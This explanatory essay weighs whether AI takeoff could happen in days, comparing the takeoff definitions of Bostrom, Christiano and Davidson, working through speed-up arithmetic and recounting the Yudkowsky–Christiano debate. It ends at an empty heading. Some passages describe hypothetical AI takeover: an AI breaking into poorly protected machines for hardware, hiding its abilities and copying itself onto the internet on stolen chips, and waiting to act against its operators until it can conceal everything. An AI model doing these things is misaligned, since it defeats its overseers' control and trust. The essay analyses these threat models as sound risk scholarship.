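# Whether AI takeoff could happen in days, and what GPT-4 and its successors show about it

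## What takeoff means, and what "in days" would require

Takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that roughly matches people to AI that far surpasses them. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones. The length of the transition matters because it limits what anyone could do in the meantime. A legislature can pass a law in two years but is unlikely to pass one in a weekend, and a developer who finds a dangerous flaw in one system needs time to fix it before the next one is running. Estimates range from minutes to decades. Part of this range reflects disagreement about how AI will develop, but much of it comes from people choosing different start and end points.

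### How developers build and measure AI models

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network and has it predict each next fragment, while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right prediction more likely. This occupies thousands of specialized chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the training time for a leading model at about three months. Post-training comes next and takes much less time. The developer trains the model further on worked examples, on human ratings of its answers or on problems with checkable solutions, and may add tools or better instructions. People then run the model to answer questions or do work. Running it also takes chips, so experiments, training runs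 and working copies compete for the same hardware.

Compute means both that hardware and the number of operations it performs. Because better algorithms achieve more with each operation, forecasters also use effective compute, which *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) calculates as software quality multiplied by physical compute. If one operation with 2025 software achieves what ten did with 2020 software, it counts as ten. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, with physical compute growing 4.2-fold and algorithms improving threefold. They also estimate that a thousandfold increase has produced about one step in ability the size of the gap between OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4. At the recent pace, such a step takes about three years.

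Researchers test what a model can do by scoring it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Benchmarks make models comparable, but they are only a proxy for real-world ability. The forecasting group AI Futures Project concedes this in *AI Futures Model* (2025), though its own forecasts extrapolate from a benchmark.

### Rival clocks

The best-known definition of takeoff comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines it as the period between a machine reaching roughly human level and reaching "strong superintelligence", an intellect vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, lists two intermediate milestones: the "crossover", after which the system's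 own work drives most of its further improvement, and the point where a single system is as capable as human civilization.

None of these marks would be easy to recognize during a takeoff, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, describes the criteria for takeoff having occurred as generally ambiguous. The terms for takeoff speed are also used inconsistently. The discussion forum LessWrong uses "hard takeoff" for anything from minutes to months, so it would call a three-month takeoff hard, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

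In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that uses world output instead of AI milestones. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) quotes it alongside about a dozen alternatives. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if it does not. (Barnett adds that output might never double within a year, and calls this "no takeoff".) Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times what the world economy has managed in recent decades, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with his fast one. The test uses a quantity that economists already measure, but it depends on the order of the doublings and doesn't specify how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take.

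Davidson, who wrote the 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from a much earlier point than Bostrom. His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from switching and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough compute to run all the copies of the AI. Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving might account for 5%, while at 50% AI could already be transforming the economy.

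Davidson's results show how much such choices matter. The median simulated takeoff lasts 2.9 years when measured by tasks across the whole economy, and 4.3 years when measured by tasks in AI software and hardware research. The simulated technology is the same in both cases. AI probably gets through the first fifth of research tasks earlier than the first fifth of all tasks, so takeoff measured by research tasks starts earlier and lasts longer.

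The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, describes takeoff with a series of milestones. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system that matches the best human AI researcher, works faster, and is cheap enough for a company to run many copies. The last milestone is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project defines "much better" as a lead over the best humans that is twice their lead over the median professional. This threshold is still lower than Bostrom's, which requires the AI to outclass humanity as a whole.

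A hypothetical example shows how much these measures of takeoff speed can differ. Suppose AI can readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks in January of year 1. Progress is quick but unremarkable until 1 March of year 4, when AI first matches the best human professionals at everything, including AI research, with enough copies to replace them all. By 8 March, it far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. The economy changes more slowly because companies have to build factories and rewrite contracts. It doubles between years 3 and 7, and first doubles within a single year in year 8.

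| Clock | Starts | Stops | Result for this history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Roughly human-level AI | Intellect vastly beyond all humanity's | 7 days: fast |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence | 7 days at most |
| Davidson | AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could automate 100% | 3 years and 2 months |
| Christiano | No start or stop, only the order of doublings | | Slow |

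Both "days" and "years" can correctly describe this takeoff, depending on which period is measured. The period Davidson measures ends almost exactly where Bostrom's begins, so a long result for one is compatible with a very short result for the other. Davidson guesses that the later period would last less than a year. A claim about "days" is therefore most useful when it refers to the period that begins once AI can do all the work of AI research. This reading also favors the claim most, because it leaves out the earlier years of partial automation.

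### When takeoff starts, how long it lasts, and when the world feels it

People often confuse arguments about takeoff with arguments about timelines, which are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. If the first human-level system appeared in 2060 and superintelligence followed within a week, takeoff would be late but very fast. The distinction matters now because many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their forecast is about when takeoff would start, so someone could accept it and still expect takeoff to last years. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a survey of these revised forecasts, that different people "are talking about different things".

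How fast AI changes the physical world is a separate question. Davidson's shorter post about the 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the growth in what AI could do, from impact takeoff, the growth in what it actually does. Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them. Assuming that the AI does what its makers intend, Davidson expected deployment across more than 95% of tasks to take about ten years, because businesses adopt technology slowly, threatened workers resist, and people are wary of handing over decisions. If the AI does not do what its makers intend, Davidson expects impact takeoff to be the faster of the two, with a sudden impact when AI systems stop waiting for permission.

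In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra prefers to measure takeoff entirely by its outward effects. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in one calendar year once AI has automated their intellectual work. On the classic fast view, as Cotra describes it, AI goes through a software-driven explosion for months while physical technology barely moves. Inventions that would have taken people centuries then arrive within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs robots and chip factories as well as software, so outsiders see physical signs earlier and the whole process takes years. "Days" can therefore describe either the growth of the AI's abilities or the burst of inventions afterward, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

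### "Days" as a number

Davidson's report treats the length of takeoff as a distance divided by an average speed. The same division turns "days" into something that evidence can bear on. Measure the distance in years of progress at some earlier, human-driven pace, and call it N. If AI covers that distance in D days, the average speed-up factor over the period is

speed-up = 365 × N / D.

Five years of progress in one week requires 365 × 5 / 7, or about 260. The table gives the factor for other combinations.

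| Distance, at the earlier pace | In a day | In a week | In 30 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 365 | 52 | 12 | 1 |
| 5 years | 1,825 | 261 | 61 | 5 |
| 20 years | 7,300 | 1,043 | 243 | 20 |
| 100 years | 36,500 | 5,214 | 1,217 | 100 |

A takeoff could therefore happen in days if progress sped up enormously, or if superintelligence turned out to be only a short way beyond human level. If the distance were six months of progress at the normal rate, a 26-fold speed-up would cover it in a week.

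Nobody knows the distance. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long people would need without AI help, on a fixed stock of chips. Their median guesses were 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human researcher, and another 95 years to get from there to superintelligence. Covering those 114 years in a week would require a speed-up of nearly 6,000. They estimated that AI would speed up the work by a factor of 25 at the start of this stretch, 250 at the intermediate milestone and 2,000 at the end. Even at a constant 2,000, the 114 years would take three weeks. But their ranges are very wide. At the low ends, the two gaps shrink to 2.3 and 2.4 years, and a constant speed-up of 250 would cover both in a week. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that these numbers rest largely on intuition, and the AI Futures Project has since replaced the model.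 The numbers still suggest that assuming a distance of five years is generous to the case for takeoff in days.

The figure of 260 also doesn't account for hardware. Over the past few years, progress has come from both more chips and better software, but a week is too short to build many chips. Nearly all of the progress would have to come from software, unless the developer could pull a lot of existing chips off other jobs. At the growth rates that Davidson and colleagues use (4.2-fold a year from compute, threefold from algorithms), five years of overall progress equals about eleven and a half years of software progress alone. Fitting that into a week would mean improving software some 600 times faster than people have been doing it. So it matters whether a quoted speed-up refers to all AI progress or only to algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factors refer only to algorithms.

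The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that the developer Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and that it attributes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration to AI. The estimate rests on scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check much of it. Taken at face value, a factor of 2 turns five years of progress into two and a half. Reaching a factor of 260 would take about seven more doublings of speed. That does not rule out a takeoff in days, since the argument for a fast takeoff is that each doubling would come sooner than the last, but the feedback would have to add far more speed than the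 estimated gain so far.

Davidson and colleagues' speculative upper estimate is that effective compute could double every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace, though they allow that it might go faster still. At that rate, one GPT-sized step would take ten days, and five years of progress would take about eighteen days. They consider a takeoff on Bostrom's fast schedule very unlikely, because compute is limited and training a new model takes months.

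### Why GPT-4 became a test case

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, followed by GPT-4 Turbo that November and GPT-4o in May 2024. Competing models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 came out in the same period. The GPT-4 era ends in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering.

GPT-4 drew attention in the takeoff debate partly because its scores on exams written for people made "roughly human level" a plausible description of an existing system for the first time. Davidson and colleagues say that the language models of early 2025 were arguably already human-level by the standards of the older discussion, and that superintelligence had not followed. If that is right, takeoff as Bostrom measures it, from roughly human level to superintelligence, had already lasted far longer than days.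 But the human-level label is disputable, since GPT-4 could pass exams but could not do a researcher's job. People did nearly all of the research that produced its successors, so if takeoff starts with a superhuman AI researcher, it had not begun.

CeSIA, a French AI safety center, explains fast takeoff in its teaching material by contrasting the gradual improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with an AI system that makes an equally large gain in days or even hours. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, about a thousand days before GPT-4. Developers would have had to work about 145 times faster to make the same gain in a week.

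## The case that takeoff could take days

Those who think takeoff could last days expect machines to take over AI development and get better at it as they go, since no team of people could work 145 times faster than OpenAI did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The argument begins with Good's 1965 paper. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined such a machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so each machine could build a better successor, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would unquestionably follow. He thought people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

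Good's argument does not set a speed for the explosion. If each machine took ten years to design the next, the explosion would last longer than a human lifetime. Good also assumed that the gains would not dwindle. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. The machines would never get more than about 21% better than the first. A takeoff in days requires both sustained gains and very short design rounds, and later writers tried to give reasons to expect both.

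### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the question as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether from the developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't establish how fast takeoff would be, but it lets us consider optimization power and recalcitrance separately.

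Bostrom expected optimization power to surge after the crossover, because each gain in the system's intelligence would then add to the effort behind the next gain. In the simplest case, all the effort comes from the AI and is proportional to its intelligence, so O = cI for some constant c. If recalcitrance (R) stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 × R/c units of time. Successive doublings get faster if recalcitrance falls and slower if it rises. Whether the first doubling takes a day or a decade depends on R/c, which nobody has measured.

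Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall, partly because of two "overhangs", existing resources that an AI could suddenly start to use. One is hardware. If only the software is missing, there may already be enough chips to run it at great scale when someone develops it. The other is content, because an AI that learned to read well could work through the world's existing text. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though a slow one remained possible.

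A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* called this case weak because overhangs are one-off gains that developers have probably used up already, which leaves the argument resting on an enormous increase in optimization power. The development of GPT-4 and its rivals supports this objection, because developers had already trained these models on vast amounts of text, using thousands of chips, while people were still doing nearly all the research.

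### Reinvested gains

The most detailed case for a very fast takeoff comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued it against the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person in 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for a sudden explosion in one AI's abilities. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He was less definite in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he wrote that the climb to superintelligence might take months or years, or days or seconds.

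*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains the basic mechanism with a bond. An investor who spends the interest earns the same amount every year, but one who uses it to buy more bonds sees earnings grow exponentially. People similarly use knowledge to produce more knowledge, but they cannot use it to improve their own brains, which have stayed much the same throughout the history of science. An AI that does AI research could use its findings to improve itself, and so do better research. Yudkowsky thought that such a loop would either fizzle out or grow explosively. He considered growth at a comfortable human pace unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

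Readers objected at once. One pointed out that the growth rate in the bond equation can take any value, with no line between slow and fast. Another, Phil Goetz, asked how someone who declined to make numerical predictions could rule out six months. Yudkowsky replied that human timescales are a small part of all possible timescales, just as livable temperatures are a small part of those found in the universe, so an AI would probably develop faster or slower than human timescales. Goetz answered that AI starts out tied to the human timescale, because people will do the work of improving it for years. His answer is a good one, because if people hand over research gradually, the speed of progress has to pass through intermediate values, and the two sides disagree about how long it stays there. The bond argument supports acceleration much better than it supports a takeoff in days.

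The argument also needs evidence that extra intelligence remains useful, which Yudkowsky looked for in human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it doesn't seem to have needed ten times as long for each successive improvement in our ancestors' brains. Nor did it need a hundredfold increase in brain size, since human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. Brains also use about a fifth of the body's energy. If more thinking had stopped being worth that energy, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, since a smaller brain could have done the same work. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better "software" must have made additional "hardware" more valuable. Yudkowsky infers that if a constant pressure produced steady gains, a pressure that increases with every gain should produce accelerating gains.

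Yudkowsky takes seriously the rival explanation that people outclass chimpanzees mainly because language allows millions of them to pool what they know, and that a species can cross that threshold only once. He replies that humanity may be barely over the threshold, since people cannot copy a skill from one brain to another as computers could. He also concedes that different problems are hard for evolution and for engineers. The fossil record is some evidence against returns that collapse at or before the human level, but it is little help in judging whether the next stage would take a week or twenty years.

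### The nuclear pile

A small change can sometimes have a very large effect. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called k. When k is 0.9994, one split leads to a chain of about 1,700 in total before the chain dies out, but when k is 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing. Fermi had correctly calculated that k would pass 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers. During the 28 minutes he let the reaction run, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

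The equivalent for AI would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Researchers could raise that number slowly for decades and see only modest gains, but a small increase that took it past 1 could make the improvements compound.

The pile also shows how much the length of a round matters. When the intensity grows by a factor of 1.0006 per round, it takes about 1,150 rounds to double. Fermi's doublings took two minutes because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, which stretched the average round to about a tenth of a second. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons that come out at once, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster, with the same gain per round. Yudkowsky's "prompt" AI could likewise reinvest its gains immediately, by rewriting code or renting computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

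The pile shows that a process can have a sharp threshold, but not that AI research has one, and Yudkowsky didn't offer it as proof that AI would behave the same way. A reactor repeats one reaction, while an AI would have to find a new improvement every time. Fermi also had a theory that predicted the layer at which the pile would sustain a chain reaction, whereas Yudkowsky, as a commenter on the 2008 post noted, had no model that could put numbers on the AI version.

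### Thinking speed and spare hardware

A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, whereas an ordinary processor in 2008 could take two billion sequential steps in a second. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things in parallel. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky suspected that a well-designed program on a midsize computer cluster could think much faster than a person. If it thought 1,000 times faster, it would do 19 years of thinking in a week.

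But research also needs experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. Yudkowsky replied that thinking must be the limit in most laboratories, because they close at night. If instruments were the limit, researchers would run them around the clock, as astronomers and particle physicists do. AI developers, however, resemble the astronomers, because their experiments have to wait for chips. By 2013 Yudkowsky doubted that faster hardware would be a main driver of an explosion and expected better algorithms to matter more. He also acknowledged that slow physical equipment might slow an explosion, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in the pile.

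Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could use biology to get around slow equipment. If it could predict how proteins fold, it might email designs to laboratories, some of which delivered in 72 hours, and use the products to build molecular factories. Even then, a single order would take three days. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures, but no molecular factories followed. This suggests that the step from solving protein folding to building molecular machinery is longer than Yudkowsky thought, though it does not refute his scenario, because AlphaFold was a specialized system that could not plan such a project.

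Spare hardware is a more direct route to speed. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI on 1,000 processors that needs fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already planned. It then rents far more computing power, or breaks into poorly protected machines. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the hardware might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself, which cuts fifty years to five, still far longer than days. But every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times as much hardware and so have a larger effect. This might push the loop past its threshold, as adding bricks did for the nuclear pile. The AI could also gain hardware quickly, since a program might spread to 5,000 times as many computers in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

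Yudkowsky also expected an AI to choose the quickest investments first, because small gains compound. A gain of 0.1% an hour, compounded hourly, comes to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than a project that returns a hundredfold in the same time. An AI would therefore rewrite code and rent computers long before it built factories, for as long as such quick improvements lasted.

The hardware scenario is most plausible for a small project. A developer that already trains on thousands of chips would need tens of millions for the same 10,000-fold increase, and other companies are using most of the chips that exist. So it would have to get most of its acceleration from better algorithms.

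### The narrow human range

Besides these arguments about speed, Yudkowsky argued that the distance across the human range is short. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the best-known statement of this claim, contrasts two scales of intelligence. In everyday life, the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. On a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and any other minds physics allows, the two are very close together, because their brains have the same parts and are built to nearly the same plan. An AI improving at a steady rate would therefore seem stuck below human level for years and then pass the whole human range in a moment. Bostrom repeated the comparison.

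When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a 2006 conference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Who is correct depends on what the scale measures. Yudkowsky is surely right if it measures brain anatomy, but Einstein is enormously far from the average person in scientific output. What matters for takeoff is how much work it takes to improve an AI from the average person's level to Einstein's, which neither scale measures.

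Language models provide a rough check on the size of the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Someone who placed GPT-2 (2019) near the chimpanzee and GPT-4 (March 2023) above the village idiot should have expected an Einstein soon afterward. In November 2026, more than three and a half years after GPT-4, forecasters still thought AI that matches the best human researchers was a short time away. The labels are loose, and a single scale from mouse to Einstein describes AI badly, because AI has overtaken the best people at some tasks and remains weak at others. Still, crossing the human range has taken AI years. People did most of the research during that time, so this is better evidence about the size of the gap than about how fast a self-improving AI would cross it.

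### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

A defender of takeoff in days can accept all this and reply that language models are the wrong test, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes does in the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Byrnes disagrees, arguing that superintelligence will need a different algorithm, one closer to the brain's. The human brain shows that some algorithm can learn science, languages and engineering with a brain's worth of computation. If someone found a comparable algorithm after huge data centers had already been built, it might need only a tiny fraction of the available compute and go quickly from below human ability to above it.

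An efficient new algorithm would restore the hardware overhang, because plenty of chips would already be available to run it. A smooth record of progress in language models would also be poor evidence about a system that works differently. Byrnes's takeoff doesn't require many rounds of self-improvement, since a few large gains from a newly discovered algorithm, run on ordinary chips, could be enough.

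Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied in the comments that the extreme version is very unlikely. Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip at the time, would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. This estimate assumes that larger groups aren't deliberately holding back. Greenblatt reasoned that important abilities usually appear first in systems that use a lot of compute, and that a poor version of a technology usually comes before a good one. Greenblatt thought sudden jumps in general were more likely, giving about a 10% chance of a jump equal to at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

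Greenblatt also described how AI might cross the human range quickly without a small team or a secret algorithm. At the time, a tenfold increase in effective compute improved language models by about one standard deviation of human ability. Greenblatt could imagine this rising to between four and six standard deviations once AI reached human level, partly because a brain ten times larger might add about four. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, going from average to four standard deviations above average (about one person in 30,000) takes four years at one standard deviation per tenfold increase, and about ten months at five. For it to take a week, effective compute would also have to grow about 40 times faster. Greenblatt concluded that it would take months, or maybe weeks, rather than days.

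Greenblatt's comment supports part of the case. Returns could rise sharply near the human level, which would make extrapolation from GPT-4 and its successors misleading. But even with higher returns, takeoff wouldn't happen in days unless research also sped up enormously, and crossing the human range is only the first part of reaching superintelligence.

### Why days would matter

Yudkowsky compares the speed of an AI with human reaction times, which are weeks or months for governments and large bureaucracies and seconds or minutes for individuals. In a takeoff lasting a week, engineers might still be able to switch the system off if they realized what was happening, but governments would be too late and outside evaluators could barely begin their tests.

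In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord warns that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. Self-improvement would probably also speed up AI's abilities more than it sped up safety research or a company's deliberations. And a single AI with the wrong goals could corrupt every system it helped to build.

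Even a longer takeoff doesn't guarantee a useful warning. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Hanson noted that if an explosion took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that a project could plausibly keep its secret for two years. Another commenter added that if progress kept accelerating, the system would look unimpressive for most of that time and alarming only near the end.

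A fast takeoff would also change the competition between developers. If a rival is one week behind when the leader begins a week-long takeoff, the leader finishes just as the rival starts. Yudkowsky thought the leader could then shut down or restrict everyone else. This is more likely if there are few leading projects, they keep their methods secret, and improvements to one AI are hard to transfer to another. Hanson expected AI systems to trade improvements widely, so that no single project got far ahead. Yudkowsky considered that less likely but conceded it wasn't unthinkable, partly because chess programs had improved faster once their developers began to share code.

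### What must be true, and what the years before would look like

For takeoff to last days, measured from the point where AI can do all the work of AI research, several things have to be true together:

1. Each improvement makes further improvements easier by more than the remaining problems get harder, and this continues over a long climb.
2. Nearly all the gains come from better software, or from chips that the developer can obtain immediately.
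3. Each round is extremely short. Ten rounds in a week leave less than 17 hours for each, including any training and testing.
4. The AI can do without slow experiments, or can learn what it needs from data that people have already collected.
5. Existing hardware has room for intelligence far above the human level.
6. Earlier and weaker AI systems have not already used up the easy gains.
7. Nobody slows the process down. Yudkowsky deliberately leaves this out of the analysis and asks how fast an AI could improve if no one got in its way.

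An algorithm like the one Byrnes describes would relax the first and third conditions, since a few big gains could replace many small ones. But this argument also assumes that such an algorithm exists and that developers will not find it through a series of mediocre versions.

The view implies much less about the years before takeoff, and it gives no date. It doesn't require AI to reach Good's ultraintelligence first. Yudkowsky guessed that an explosion could start from a system well below the level of a very fast copy of the mathematician John von Neumann. The view also allows for forerunners. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky remarked that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the critical one. People had built earlier nuclear devices too, but those produced hardly any net power. On this account, the forerunners of an explosive AI would be much less useful than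 the explosive AI itself, and smooth progress among them would be no reassurance.

This makes the view hard, though not impossible, to test in advance. Greenblatt notes that Yudkowsky did not expect AI to have large economic effects before takeoff, whereas people who expected a more gradual takeoff predicted massive investment. The investment came, and Greenblatt treats it as about two-to-one evidence for the gradual view. Someone who had given the sudden view a 50% chance would then lower that to 33%.

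Yudkowsky's 2013 paper also makes a more specific prediction, that a self-improving AI should either stall without outside help or improve explosively. The range between these outcomes, where the AI improves itself steadily but slowly, may be narrow. The twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic in November 2026 looks like the beginning of that range, although people there still do part of the research. If AI takes over the rest and progress stays at a few times its old speed for years, the prediction will have been wrong.

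## The case for months to a few years

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to explode, with little in between, but Christiano expects AI to pass through that middle range and change the world a great deal on the way. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson, who thought the first human-level AIs would be computer copies of human brains. Christiano's case doesn't depend on that assumption. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he called an intelligence explosion very likely and accepted the central thesis of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about the years before the explosion.

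### Christiano's continuity argument

The argument's first premise is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both are true, the incredibly intelligent AI arrives in a world that its predecessors have already transformed. Christiano rejects the view that growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% a year (an economy doubling about every ten weeks) without passing through 30%.

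The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the main reason to believe that premise is financial. A useful AI attracts customers and investors, who pay for a better one, so by the time a transformative system is within reach, many well-funded people will already have been trying to build it. Designers also have to trade off qualities such as generality and speed, and Christiano expects the best available combinations to improve gradually.

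Human evolution looks like a counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but almost no technology. Christiano replies that natural selection favored survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and that a quantity nobody is optimizing can change abruptly as a side effect of something else. AI developers do optimize for usefulness, so it should rise more smoothly.

One reader asked whether this answer also covers von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as anyone else's. Christiano thought it did, though less well, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. He also tried comparing von Neumann to a runner who is 50% faster than normal, and used the land speed record to estimate roughly how long engineers take to make such a gain. Each 50% improvement in the record took roughly eight years, which might shrink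 to less than one in a field that moves ten times as fast. Christiano admitted that this seemed to undermine his point and that the analogy wasn't very good.

Another reader suggested that AI researchers might be solving some crucial problem with an algorithm whose running time grows far too quickly as the problem gets larger. Finding one that scales much better would produce a sudden jump, which could start a fast takeoff if enough hardware were already in place. Christiano answered that he knew of no such discovery with a significant economic impact. Even one would make him more sympathetic to the fast view, he said, and if they were common he would probably change his view a lot.

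"Slow takeoff" is a misleading name. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that if two histories reach superintelligence on the same date, AI is more capable at every earlier moment in the gradual one. Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky objected that the date isn't fixed. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so their capability curve starts rising a little before the sudden one peaks and reaches the top after it.

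### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) then debated it. Yudkowsky granted that anyone who looks hard enough can always find a predecessor, but he denied that the predecessor has to matter.

A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, broke the trend in how well computers played, though Yudkowsky thinks it contained only a small amount of new technique. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology and much less than 10% of our effect on the planet. Yudkowsky also could not think of an older firm that shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much as Amazon today.

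Even a smooth rise in ability can have abrupt effects, because the world contains thresholds. An AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what it does has good reason to wait. A small gain in ability that let it hide everything would give it good reason to act. Useful inventions face other thresholds. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when bureaucracy causes nearly all the delay. So Yudkowsky expected world output to grow at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone. That would count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test if whatever the AI builds afterward counts as output.

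Yudkowsky thought the essay also neglected self-improvement. He described a scenario in which a laboratory uses an AI on a dozen internal projects, including one to help build smaller AIs. The laboratory sets the next version to work on itself and, excited by the results, gives it ten times as much computing time. That version builds a more general AI, which hides its abilities, copies itself elsewhere on the internet and reaches superintelligence on stolen chips. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility, meant to show that an AI's predecessor can have 95% of its code but far less than 95% of its impact.

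He called Christiano's answer about chimpanzees an argument from ignorance. Evolution added a fairly small number of genes to an animal resembling a chimpanzee, and the result could eventually do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. So some small changes in design must produce a huge range of abilities. This is true whether or not evolution was selecting for those abilities, and AI researchers might come across such a change too.

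Yudkowsky's reply shows that the continuity argument isn't a proof, because similar designs don't always have similar effects. But Christiano needs only a strong tendency for them to do so in a field where many well-funded groups compete to improve something they can measure. Amazon is weak evidence against that tendency, since a shop that is 95% as good as the leader may get hardly any customers. AlphaGo is a better counterexample, although DeepMind also put far more money and hardware into Go than earlier programmers had.

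Events since 2021 partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Investors put large sums into systems well short of human level, and those systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which fits Christiano's account much better. Yudkowsky has been right so far about economic output. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, despite AI that would have surprised either of them in 2021. Christiano himself, in the discussion that followed their exchange, gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff on his own test, and 10% to 20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky described.

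### Davidson's estimate of the slope

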